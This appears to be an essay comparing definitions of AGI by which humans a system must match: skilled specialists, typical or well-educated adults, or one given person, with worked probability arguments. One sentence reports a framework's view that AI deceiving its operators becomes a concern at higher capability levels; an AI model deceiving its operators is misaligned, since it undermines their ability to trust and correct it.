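OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which humans, but it seems to imply skilled adults, with a different group for each kind of work. Most people who do valuable work have learned how to do it, and a system that outperforms humans at accountancy presumably has to outperform accountants.

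It is less clear how good these workers are. "Outperform humans" could mean doing better than the typical accountant (just above the Competent level) or better than every accountant (Superhuman). Morris and colleagues match the definition to the Exceptional level, the 99th percentile, without giving a reason. Todd takes it to mean that for almost any job you would rather hire the AI than a person. That reading makes price matter, as in AI Impacts' example of cheap, slightly worse haircuts.

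"Most" is ambiguous here too. Imagine an economy with 10 lawyers who each earn $400,000 a year and 90 call-centre workers who each earn $30,000. A system that outperforms only the lawyers covers 10 per cent of the jobs and about 60 per cent of the wages. This system is an AGI if "most economically valuable work" means most of the value, but it falls far short if the phrase means most of the work.

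OpenAI's charter also requires autonomy, which Morris and colleagues grade on a separate scale because people may choose to keep a capable system under close control. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021.

OpenAI's own benchmark for this kind of work gives a better idea of which humans the company has in mind. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in the largest sectors of the American economy. The tasks came from the work of professionals with at least 4 years in the occupation (14 on average) and a record of recognition, promotion and management. These professionals also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The tasks took an expert 7 hours on average. Other professionals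 in the same occupation then compared a model's work with the human expert's without being told which was which, although quirks of style sometimes gave the model away.

If each expert's work were always of the same quality, a system's percentile among the experts would be the share of them it beat, and a win rate of one half would put it at their median. But the experts were a selected group. If they all came from the top half of their occupations, for instance, their median would be the 75th percentile of the occupation, and beating half of them would take more than the Competent level requires but less than Expert. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of the comparisons.

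Even so, GDPval tests only part of what a worker does. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models precise instructions with the full context, and left out tasks that depend on talking to other people or on a lot of unwritten knowledge. In a real job, workers often have to work out what the task is, and the models did worse when the instructions contained less context.

Sam Altman described a different human in 2023, when he called AGI "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a coworker", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI*. The phrase could refer to the median adult or to the median person whom a firm would actually hire for the job. If only 2 per cent of adults have the skill a job requires, the median adult is at the 50th percentile for that skill and the median hire is at roughly the 99th. IBTimes UK reports that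 critics took the remark as a threat to replace people of middling ability, but on the second reading the threat is to the average professional.

OpenAI has not settled the matter since. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) repeats the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but does not define AGI. Tech Trenches' newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (September 2026) says that the charter's wording still stands but that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft has used a different test. Under the 2023 version, AGI reportedly meant systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. That threshold involves no human, and a narrow system could meet it by selling well enough. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said after the contract changed in 2026 that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI also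 left GDPval, the evidence closest to its own definition, out of the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, the model he was presenting. This omission doesn't show that the model would have scored badly.

### Employers hire specialists

Todd gives the main argument for using skilled adults. AI can already do things that most humans can't, such as winning a gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad, but Todd thinks that beating randomly selected humans "isn't very interesting" because employers look for specialists to fill most jobs.

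The argument is strongest for rare skills. Most adults know no Finnish, so the median adult would score close to zero on a Finnish translation test. A program that knew 50 words would beat that score, but nobody would pay for its translations. The same is true of most specialised work, such as drafting a contract or reading an X-ray, so a machine's usefulness is best judged by comparing it with a typical specialist rather than a typical adult.

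The threshold also matters to Todd because he thinks a system that could do almost everything people do would be more like an addition to the workforce, while AI with a narrower range of abilities than a human remains a tool that makes people more productive. The broader system could also do the research that improves AI. Whether it could take over a job depends on how it compares with the people who do that job now.

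But employers hire specialists for one job at a time. A law firm that wants a system to draft contracts doesn't care whether it can also read X-rays. The hiring argument therefore supports comparing a system with lawyers on legal tasks and with radiologists on X-rays, but it doesn't show that one system has to match both. Someone who accepted the argument completely could drop the word "AGI" and keep a list of occupations in which machines match the people who do them. Todd is sympathetic to this and would prefer people to talk about specific abilities, such as automating AI research or doing most remote work.

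Employers also hire many people who cannot do the job yet, because they will learn it. The ability to learn many different jobs is a large part of what "general" means when applied to people. Comparing an AI system with adults who are already skilled leaves this ability out, unless learning is one of the tasks.

A reader of Todd's essay raised a different problem, that an expert's skill depends on tools and time. A mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and considerably more again with mathematical software. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. They suggest following ordinary practice, so a test of a self-driving car might compare it with people who drive with modern safety aids. This is reasonable for cars, but if skilled adults may use the latest AI system, each new system would have to beat professionals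 working with its predecessor, and the threshold would rise with every release.

### A typical specialist in every field

A median accountant is an ordinary person, but someone who is also a median translator, radiologist, programmer and lawyer is not. As a rough estimate, if 2 per cent of adults have each skill, 1 per cent of adults are above the median for people who have it. If the skills were independent, one adult in 10,000 would be above the median in two of them, and one in 100 million in four, or about 60 of some 6 billion adults. For all five skills, the expected number would be less than one.

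Correlation between abilities makes such combinations of skills more common. But training takes time, and the years someone spends learning accountancy can't also be spent learning radiology. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least 4 years of experience in an occupation. One person would need 176 years to gain that minimum in each of the 44 occupations they studied.

A system at the median of every skill would thus exceed any living person, even though its level is called "Competent". Like the composite best human, it is an imaginary person assembled from many real ones, but it is less extreme because it combines typical practitioners instead of champions. Hendrycks and colleagues, who set the threshold at a well-educated adult, reject this kind of standard for AGI. They call the combined knowledge and skills of all well-educated adults "a superhuman aggregate" and write that their own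 definition is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". "Economy-level" describes the skilled-adult threshold well, because a system that met it could do the mental work of an average member of every profession, which is roughly the mental work of a country's whole workforce.

This is a serious objection to calling the threshold "human-level", but it matters less to people trying to predict the effect on jobs. Firms can run many copies of one system, with some doing the accounts and others reading X-rays. The effect on employment would be the same whether or not any human could do both.

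Morris and colleagues in effect answer the objection by not choosing a single threshold. One of their six principles is that a definition should describe the path to AGI rather than an endpoint. They based their levels on the standard ones for self-driving cars, which let regulators discuss partly automated driving without first agreeing on when a car is "really" autonomous. This lets them place earlier definitions at different levels, with the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI at Emerging, Legg's old definition at Competent, and OpenAI's at Exceptional. They also expect widespread job losses around Expert, and think AI deceiving its operators is mostly a concern at Exceptional and above.

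The levels help specify how skilled a system must be. A forecaster who wants the median practitioner as the threshold and one who, like the Forecasting Research Institute, wants the 90th-percentile professional can each name a level instead of arguing about the term AGI. But every level from Competent to Exceptional compares the system with a different group of specialists on each task, so the person it has to match is imaginary. No level describes a system about as capable as one ordinary, competent person. Such a system would be above Emerging, which covers systems at the level of unskilled people, but below Competent, which requires the skill of an average professional in most fields.

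People still want a single threshold for AGI, even with the levels. Morris and colleagues say that Competent AGI "best corresponds to many prior conceptions of AGI", and Todd lists the 50th percentile of skilled humans as DeepMind's definition. Morris and colleagues make a more useful suggestion that the documents developers publish with each model should list the mixture of levels it has reached, for example Competent at short essays and Emerging at mathematics. Readers could then apply any threshold to that list.

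### Tasks that nearly everyone can do

For everyday tasks, the skilled-adult rule sets almost the same threshold as the median of all adults. If 97 per cent of adults can find their way around a building, the median of those who can is at the 51.5th percentile of all adults. The rule therefore requires a system to match a typical adult at finding a room, but a typical surgeon at planning an operation.

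Percentiles also stop working when nearly everyone does a task perfectly. Suppose a test involves counting the chairs in 100 photographs, and 95 per cent of adults get every photograph right. If a percentile is the share of people who score lower, a system with a perfect score is only at the 5th percentile and can never be Competent. If the system only has to equal the score of the person at each percentile, correcting its last mistake moves it from below Competent to Exceptional. Neither result is sensible, so for such tasks it would be better to ask whether the system makes few enough mistakes for people to rely on it.

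Morris and colleagues come close to this in their rule for critics, who can disqualify a system just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system "cannot adequately perform". "Adequately" sets a fixed standard instead of a rank, and "people can typically do" gives everyday tasks more weight than specialised ones. Most people can't read an X-ray, so failing at that doesn't disqualify a system.

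This does not fit well with the other half of the framework's test, which requires a system to pass most of the tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 70 everyday tasks and 30 specialised ones. A system that passes all the specialised tasks and 25 of the everyday ones has passed 55 out of 100, a majority, but has failed 45 tasks that people can typically do. One sentence of the framework would make it Competent and another would rule that out. A trained radiologist who passes every everyday task and the one in her specialty scores 71, which is also a majority, but she would fail if the rule required 90.

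That example is artificial, but Todd described a similar pattern in real systems in early 2026. He judged that AI was at expert level on coding tasks of several hours, but worse than almost all humans at jobs such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. He also thought it was worse at learning from long experience and at judging how confident to be. People can do all three without professional training. If he was right, those systems would also have failed a comparison with the typical adult, so the skilled-adult threshold was not what kept them from being AGI.

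Learning is a special case because a test of it may use a game invented last week, which no adults are skilled at. Such a test measures the ability to pick up a new game, which nearly everyone has, so the comparison is again with nearly all adults. Morris and colleagues consider learning essential to generality, though they leave open whether a system that cannot learn should fail automatically. One good reason to fail it is that a developer could in principle train a system separately for every profession on the list to match the median practitioner in each. If that system then learned a new game more slowly than most people do, it would lack the ability that made those practitioners skilled.

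## The typical adult as the threshold

Under this threshold, a system has to follow a conversation, pick up the rules of a game and remember what somebody told it two days earlier. It need not read an X-ray or translate Finnish, because a typical adult can't. Three versions of the threshold appeared in 2025 and 2026. They differ in which adult they choose, and even more in how they combine the results.

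### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which nearly all the major IQ tests now follow. Researchers developed the theory over decades by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. It has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

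| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From single letters to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
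| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information for days | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

On-the-spot reasoning shows how a system earns its points.

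| Part | Points available | What a system has to do | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | Reach 86% on a set of logic questions | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | Rank high among people on pattern puzzles | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | Reach the human level (87.5% and 85.4%) on two tests about what others believe | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | Reach 90% on two planning tests | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Make fewer than 15 errors in a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning | 0 |

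The pattern puzzles are Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out the missing piece of a design. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets, each with a version in pictures and a version in words. For each version, they average the system's percentile over the two sets. The system earns no points for an average below the 50th percentile, 1 point from the 50th up to the 90th, and 2 points from the 90th up, for a maximum of 4 points across the two versions.

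GPT-5 probably earned both of its points on problems given in words. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report that models did worse than most people on problems shown as pictures, but that the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher with a text description, which put them ahead of most people. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott suspect that the weakness is in perception rather than reasoning. As evidence, they cite an engineer who enlarged some visual puzzles without changing their logic and found that the models did much worse.

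Many points are all-or-nothing, so the total can hide progress. A system earns the 2 points for visual reasoning only if it scores above 80 per cent on each of five benchmarks. On part of one of them, a test of spatial reasoning, Khoja and Hiscott report 43.8 per cent for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 70.8 per cent for GPT-5, against a human average of 88.9. This large improvement earned GPT-5 no points. Its total of 57 therefore does not mean that it had 57 per cent of an adult's ability, or that it had come 57 per cent of the way to that level.

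The zero for memory storage results from strict testing rules. The tester tells the system something, such as the hobbies of several invented people or the steps of a new cipher. After the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, the tester asks about it in a new session, with external tools switched off. GPT-4 and GPT-5 retained nothing from their conversations, so they could not answer. Developers often work around this by pasting everything relevant into one very long prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

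Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two scores on the definition's website in August 2026. Khoja put the chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 at 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. He expected ordinary engineering to fill every gap except memory storage, which he thought needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. When the magazine AI Frontiers later recirculated his essay with Hiscott, Khoja added that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast. But a score above 95 isn't quite AGI by this definition, because a system could score 96 without earning any of the 4 points given for not making up facts.

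### Would a well-educated adult score 100?

Hendrycks and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything they test, and that by "well-educated" they do not mean having a college degree. Todd, however, describes 100 per cent as the human level, which is how most readers would understand it.

Few graduates would come close to 100. Full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and calculus with several variables. The 2 points for science require the top grade in two subjects on Advanced Placement exams, which American students take for college credit. Hendrycks and colleagues put that grade at roughly the 80th percentile or higher, and only among students who sit the exams. Someone exactly at the median on Raven's puzzles would get 2 of the 4 points for induction. One memory test requires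 people to recall 90 per cent of a list of 10 to 20 words two days after seeing it. Many would fail it, although very few would score zero for the whole ability, as GPT-5 did.

The scoring of two groups of tests guarantees that well-educated adults lose points on average. Each of the ten speed tests is worth 1 point, which a system earns by matching the average well-educated adult. About half of well-educated adults are slower than that on any given test, so they would average about 5 out of 10 for speed. Another 6 points, for quickly producing words and ideas, depend on matching the typical well-educated adult, and the group would average about 3. On average, well-educated adults would therefore lose about 8 of these 16 points, and their average total could not be much above 92 out of 100.

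The definition therefore describes a well-educated adult, but the scoring sets the threshold higher. This matters when people use GPT-5's score of 57 to judge how far it is from humans. If real graduates averaged 75, GPT-5 would have been 18 points behind them, instead of the 43 points between its score and 100, though with a much stranger mix of strengths and weaknesses.

The fixed list of abilities is an advantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, gives the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues a high mark for breadth because psychologists settled the structure in advance, so nobody can pass a system by choosing tests that suit it. The comparison also finds the definition ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether a system needs only to perform each task when asked. A system could presumably score 100 and, unlike a typical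 adult, never start anything on its own.

Using human tests at all is also a problem. A short puzzle test is informative about a person because of the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one cognitive test to do well on others. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for AI, so they weight the ten abilities equally. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives evidence that the pattern is unstable. On a set of four benchmarks, a single underlying dimension accounted for 92 per cent of the differences between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64 per cent once reasoning models arrived. In another comparison, language models ranked differently on human psychological questionnaires than on related behavioural tasks. A model's success on Raven's puzzles therefore shows only that it can do those puzzles, and any broader conclusion requires further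 tests.

### Ten faculties and no total

Burnell and colleagues also test ten faculties, but they don't add up the scores. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

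The two lists differ in ways that could change the verdict on a system. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score. Burnell and colleagues want testers to record speed but leave it out of their ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also count metacognition and attention as faculties, while the other list covers them only indirectly. And they test a whole system with its built-in tools, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools for the memory tests. A chatbot that saves notes between sessions might therefore pass one memory test and fail the other, depending on whether the notes count as an external tool.

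For each faculty, Burnell and colleagues would calculate the percentage of their sample, adults with at least an upper secondary education, that the system outperforms on the same tasks under the same conditions. The ten percentages form a profile, and the paper describes three kinds:

| Profile | What Burnell and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|
| Below the median on at least one faculty | Significant weaknesses; likely to struggle in some real situations |
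| Above the median on all ten | Matches the capabilities of at least half the sample; likely to do well in many real situations |
| At the 99th percentile on all ten | Matches almost anyone in the sample |

The paper does not name any of the three profiles as the point where AGI begins. The middle profile is the typical-adult threshold, and the third is close to the best human. The paper also considers requiring a system to equal the best score in the sample, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

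The paper's profiles are all hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks can't support real ones, because they have large gaps in their coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and because many good tests are public and may have ended up in training data. They are working with academics on private tests.

### Baby, weak and strong AGI

A 2025 proposal divides the threshold into three grades. *Strong AGI* can do everything the average person can do on a computer. *Weak AGI* reasons as well as the average person but may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to learn as it goes. *Baby AGI* can solve new problems well within the human range of ability, even if below average. According to the proposal, baby AGI clearly existed by then and weak AGI was close. A machine that matched the best humans would count as weak superintelligence.

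The weak and strong grades suit systems with uneven abilities, because they separate reasoning from the other skills people use at a computer. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which rules it out as strong AGI but not as weak AGI. But "average human-level reasoning" is no easier to measure than the other skills. Judged on Raven's puzzles, GPT-5 would have counted as weak AGI only if the tester presented them in words rather than pictures.

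The threshold "everything the average person can do on a computer" also gives odd results for skills that people could easily learn but mostly haven't. Many adults don't know the rules of chess, so a system that can't play chess would match them. One suggested fix is to compare the system with the median person after a month of training, or after whatever training the task normally requires. That sets a standard between the typical adult and the skilled practitioner. It also tests the ability to learn in every task, provided the system gets only the same amount of training.

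### How many people are above ten medians?

A system with the middle profile outperforms half the sample on each faculty, but the people in that half differ from faculty to faculty. Burnell and colleagues' conclusion about this profile is therefore less obvious than it sounds.

The earlier figure of 1 person in 1,024 assumed that the ten abilities are independent. Half the sample is then above the median on perception, half of those people are also above it on generation, and so on through ten halvings:

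(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

By symmetry, 1 in 1,024 people are also below the median on all ten. Everyone else is better at something than a system that is exactly at every median.

Human abilities are positively correlated, so suppose instead that the correlation between every pair of faculties is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that people rank in the same order on both. A simple model produces this correlation. Give each person a general ability *G*, which counts towards all ten faculties, and ten specific abilities *S*₁ to *S*₁₀, which count towards one each. All eleven numbers are independent and come from the same bell curve, centred on zero. The score on faculty *i* is then

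*X*ᵢ = *G* + *S*ᵢ

Any two of a person's scores share *G*, which accounts for half the variation in each, so their correlation is 0.5. The median score on every faculty is zero, so a person is above the median on faculty *i* when *G* + *S*ᵢ > 0, or equivalently *S*ᵢ > −*G*. The person is therefore above all ten medians exactly when −*G* is less than all ten *S*'s.

A bell curve centred on zero is symmetric, so −*G* has the same distribution as *G*. That makes −*G* and the ten *S*'s eleven independent numbers from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to be the smallest, so −*G* is the smallest 1 time in 11, or about 9 per cent of the time. Again by symmetry, a system exactly at every median outperforms 1 person in 11 on everything.

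The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. The real correlations could be higher, because the faculties overlap by design, with two of them combining the others. But in a numerical calculation with the same model, the figure is only about 23 per cent at a correlation of 0.8, and it reaches 50 per cent only when the correlation is perfect.

In this model, the claim about half the sample is true of the average over all ten faculties, because half of all people have an average below zero. It is false if matching people means doing at least as well as they do on every faculty. To be sure of matching half the sample in that sense, a system would need to be at the 95th percentile on all ten. At most 5 per cent of people would then beat it on each faculty, so at most 10 × 5 = 50 per cent could beat it on any of them. The claim that the third profile matches almost anyone also holds in this sense,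 because at most 10 per cent of people would beat a system at the 99th percentile on any of the ten faculties.

Burnell and colleagues also write that a system which lags behind humans in one or more faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If "behind humans" means below the median, and scores on different faculties correlate at 0.5, then ten people in eleven also lag in at least one faculty.

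### The adults outside the sample

The adults in these definitions are more educated than adults in general. Probably about half the world's adults have finished upper secondary school, although the share varies enormously between countries. If the share were exactly half and everyone with less schooling scored below everyone in the sample, the sample's median would be at the 75th percentile of all adults, by the same arithmetic as for skilled adults. If schooling made no difference, the median would be at the 50th. The actual percentile is presumably between the two and varies by faculty, because school teaches people history and chemistry but does much less to improve their ability to tell where a sound is coming from.

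In countries where schooling expanded recently, the education requirement of Burnell and colleagues also makes the sample younger than the adult population.

The ages of the people tested also affect the scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which processing speed peaks at about 18 or 19, while knowledge peaks much later and holds up for longer. A sample of students would therefore set a higher standard for speed and a lower one for knowledge than a sample of pensioners. A composite that used the best age for each ability would be harder to match than either sample.

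The "well-educated" threshold also leaves out many well-educated people. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. One asks for the missing word in "White Christmas", and others come from American exams. An engineer in Dhaka who reads only Bengali would lose marks for spelling and punctuation, however well she could reason. Translation could fix the spelling test, but the popular culture test would need different questions in every country.

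### Should the definition include ordinary people?

The main argument for this threshold is that people are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes nearly all of them, as the composite best human does, no longer describes the kind of intelligence people have. A bus driver who has never proved a theorem can still plan a holiday, comfort a friend and work out why the washing machine has stopped, and "general" originally referred to this range of abilities.

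A second argument is that a lower milestone gives people earlier warning. If the first named milestone requires genius, people may take the absence of AGI to mean that little has happened, until machines overtake nearly everyone.

The ten medians are a problem for supporters of the first argument, who wanted a definition that ordinary people meet. If every faculty has to be above the median and the correlation between faculties is 0.5, ten in eleven people don't meet it. Supporters could require only an average score, which about half of people reach, but then a system with no lasting memory might pass because it is good at mathematics. Or they could keep a minimum for every faculty and lower it to the 5th percentile. At least half of all people would then pass on all ten faculties, whatever the correlations are, because at most 5 per cent fall short on each. This seems the better repair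 because it still excludes a system with no lasting memory.

The other objection is that the median is an arbitrary threshold. In the discussion below *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, an essay that recommends avoiding the term, a reader says he has always taken "human-level" to mean the median or average human. The essay's author replies that he can't see why crossing that line would matter more than reaching an IQ of 95, 107 or 126 (about the 37th, 68th and 96th percentiles on the usual scale). He writes that being smarter than half of humanity doesn't seem to bring "a discrete jump in risks".

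An exact line at the median is arbitrary, because nothing special happens between the 49th percentile and the 51st. One reader argues that "human-level" is still a useful term for hypothetical systems that are neither obviously worse nor obviously better than people across the board. He would count anything from about the 10th percentile upwards, which makes "human-level" a wide band and keeps the typical adult only as a rough guide.

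A better reply starts from jobs such as warehouse clerk or receptionist, which people with no special skill can learn with a few weeks or months of training. A system that matched a typical adult in everything, including learning and remembering, could learn the computer-based part of these jobs from the same training, and its owner could then copy it as often as needed. So there may well be a jump in usefulness near this threshold. But the jump would come from the ability to learn a job and remember it, which a system at the 40th percentile would probably have too. A system that forgot its training every night would lack that ability, even if it were far above the median in the other nine faculties.

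## One given person, or the least able adults, as the threshold

Nobody is the best human at everything, and nobody is an average specialist in every profession. The given-person rule compares a system with somebody real. A system counts as AGI if there is a person whom it matches or exceeds in everything that person can do mentally. In the notation used above for the best human, there must be some person *k* for whom

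*s*(*t*) ≥ *h*ₖ(*t*) on every task *t*

The person can be anyone, but has to be the same person on every task. A tester can't compare the system with a poor speller on spelling and then with someone else, who has no sense of direction, on navigation. Tasks the person can't do at all make no difference, because any system scores at least zero.

The argument for the rule is that it treats people and machines consistently. Suppose a woman never learned to read, brings up three children and runs a market stall. Everyone who knows her would agree that she has general intelligence. If a system could do every mental task she does at least as well, it would be odd to deny that it has general intelligence too, unless the term refers to something other than ability. The rule gives only a sufficient condition, so a system that doesn't match any person in this way might still count as generally intelligent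 for other reasons.

### For every task, some person

The rule "there is a person whom the system matches on every task" becomes far weaker when reordered as "for every task, there is a person whom the system matches". The second version requires only *s*(*t*) ≥ minᵢ *h*ᵢ(*t*), where minᵢ *h*ᵢ(*t*) is the lowest human score on task *t*. The threshold is then an imaginary person with the lowest human score on every task, the opposite of the composite best human.

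In the table of five people, the two versions happen to agree because Eve has the lowest human score on every test. Without her, the lowest scores are Dev's 20, 30 and 50 and Ana's 70 in the building. A system with these four scores passes the weak version. It fails the given-person rule against all four people, since Dev does better in the building and the other three people do better on the remaining tests.

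The weak version requires almost nothing when applied to a whole population, because somebody scores zero on nearly every mental task. Some people can't read, some can't recognise faces, and some can't form new memories after a brain injury. A pocket calculator therefore passes, even though it scores zero on everything except arithmetic. It fails the given-person rule because each of these people can do things it can't. Someone who can't recognise faces, for example, can still follow a conversation.

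*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that if human intelligence is mostly a collection of narrow skills, a system made of millions of specialised modules should also count as general intelligence. The paper responds to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who argue that human intelligence is impressive because it does "more with less" by compressing information and reasoning by analogy. *Emergence is Overrated* objects that this standard would exclude almost everything intelligent that people do, because analogical reasoning is rare and difficult even for humans, and human expertise fails outside its own field.

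That conclusion also requires that the modules include whatever people use to acquire new skills. An apprentice plumber starts without plumbing skills and has them three years later. A patchwork that can't extend itself would be worse than the apprentice at learning plumbing, however many other modules it had. If learning is one of the tasks, this difference counts under the given-person rule.

### How far down can the rule go?

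The rule doesn't specify which person a machine must match, so a developer would choose the easiest one. Someone in a deep coma scores zero on every task, and a stone would match that score. The person must therefore have general intelligence to begin with, so the dispute about machines becomes a dispute about which people have it.

Most people would probably say that nearly everyone has general intelligence. If that includes adults with a severe learning disability, then a system that matched one of them at every task would be an AGI. No published definition seems to propose this threshold, but the given-person rule leads to it unless the rule is limited in some way. The comparison is only about tasks and implies nothing about a person's worth or rights.

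The nearest published position is baby AGI, from the essay *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks*. According to the essay, a definition should include "at least the average human, and arguably most humans", which is still not everyone. One commenter thinks a definition that includes most humans is a bad one, because baby AGI has little to do with the dangers people discuss under the name of AGI. Another prefers researcher Steve Byrnes's description of AGI as the ability to figure out how to do something one doesn't already know how to do. Many people with a severe learning disability can do that, though slowly and for a limited range of tasks.

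Hackaday's *Why LLMs Are Less Intelligent Than Crows* (2025) questions the first step of the argument, the common assumption that every human being is intelligent because humans as a species are. That inference isn't valid as it stands, since a group can have a property that some of its members lack.

### What clinicians mean by "severe"

ICD-11's *6A00.2 Disorder of intellectual development, severe* (2024), an entry in the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, describes people whose intellectual functioning and everyday skills are about four or more standard deviations below average. On an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that is an IQ of about 40 or below. Other classifications use lower limits. For example, *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* counts an IQ of 20 to 34 as severe and anything below 20 as profound.

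People with severe intellectual disability have very limited language, learn few academic skills and usually need support every day. But they can learn simple daily routines and some self-care, and they often understand speech, according to the National Academies' *Mental Disorders and Disabilities Among Low-Income Children* (2015).

The number of such people is harder to estimate. ICD-11 puts the cut-off at roughly the 0.003rd percentile, or 3 people in 100,000, which is the share of a perfect bell curve more than four standard deviations below average. The real number is probably much higher, because genetic conditions and early brain damage add cases that the curve does not predict. *Population-Based Prevalence of Intellectual Disability and Autism Spectrum Disorders in Western Australia* cites estimates of 2 to 21 people per 1,000 for intellectual disability of any severity, with 18.3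 in one meta-analysis. If only 3 per cent of those 18.3 had a severe disability, that would be 55 people in 100,000. The share is likely to be lower among adults than among children, partly because people with more severe disabilities tend to die earlier.

Standard IQ tests can't measure these abilities well. *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* (Sansone, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) explains that most tests do not give scores below 40. The review *Assessing general cognitive and adaptive abilities in adults with Down syndrome* gives 45 as the lowest possible score on one of the best-known tests for adults. Test makers include few questions that are easy enough, and they mostly leave people with intellectual disabilities out of the samples they use to calculate norms.

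Sansone and colleagues give the example of a ten-year-old who scores 10 on a reasoning test. Children of that age average 24.31, with a standard deviation of 3.37, so the child's distance from the average is

(10 − 24.31) / 3.37 = −4.25 standard deviations

The official scoring stops at −3, so this child gets the same mark as one who scored 14. When many of a person's marks are at this floor, their profile looks flat even if their abilities are quite uneven. Sansone and colleagues recalculated the scores of 311 people with autism or fragile X syndrome (the leading inherited cause of intellectual disability), and individual strengths and weaknesses reappeared. But all of them had an official IQ between 40 and 69, so the study shows little about people with the most severe disabilities.

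This is an obstacle for the given-person rule, which needs one person's score on every task. Clinicians rely more on what someone can do in daily life. DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, grades severity by daily skills, whereas the previous edition used only IQ. ICD-11's *6A00.3 Disorder of intellectual development, profound* (2025) has the same statistical cut-off as the severe level, so only descriptions of what people can do distinguish the two.

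Because ability profiles are uneven, there may also be no single "least able adult". One man may understand more speech than his neighbour but be worse at finding his way around. Deciding which of them is less able overall requires a rule for combining abilities, which the given-person rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A low threshold that systems can still miss

This threshold is trivial to meet if the comparison uses average scores. A program that could not write a word or find a door, and scored 90 in mathematics but zero on the other three tests in the table, would average 22.5, which is more than Eve's 16.25.

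The strict rule is much harder to satisfy. A woman with a severe learning disability may learn to lay the table after some months of practice, recognise dozens of relatives and carers, and know the way home from the day centre. GPT-5, which scored zero for memory storage, could not have learned a new household routine even in ten years without outside tools, so it would have failed the rule with her as the threshold, despite its ability in mathematics.

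The word "mentally" is also hard to apply, because laying a table requires both knowing what goes where, which is mental, and moving the plates, which is not. A chatbot can list the steps perfectly, while the woman may be unable to describe them but put every fork in the right place. The winner therefore depends on whether the test is to describe the task or to do it in her kitchen. A fair test might give the system a camera view of the table and let it direct someone else's hands. The system would then have to notice, as she does, when the forks have been moved to another drawer.

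Read literally, the strict rule is so demanding that hardly anyone would pass against their own earlier scores, because performance varies from day to day. If someone took 300 tests twice and learned nothing from the first attempt, she would probably do slightly worse the second time on about half of the tests where her score changed. The rule therefore needs a margin, so that a system fails only if it is worse than the person by more than her own normal variation. Even with this margin, one real weakness is enough to fail. A system with an independent 99 per cent chance of matching her on each of 300 tasks would have only about a 5 per cent chance of matching her on all of them (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

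This strictness is the best argument for a low threshold. Systems with jagged profiles already have many rare skills, but they tend to lack abilities that almost everyone has. A threshold that requires a low level of every ability tests for the ones they lack. A system with GPT-5's mathematics that also matched this woman in everything would have the memory it needs to learn a job.

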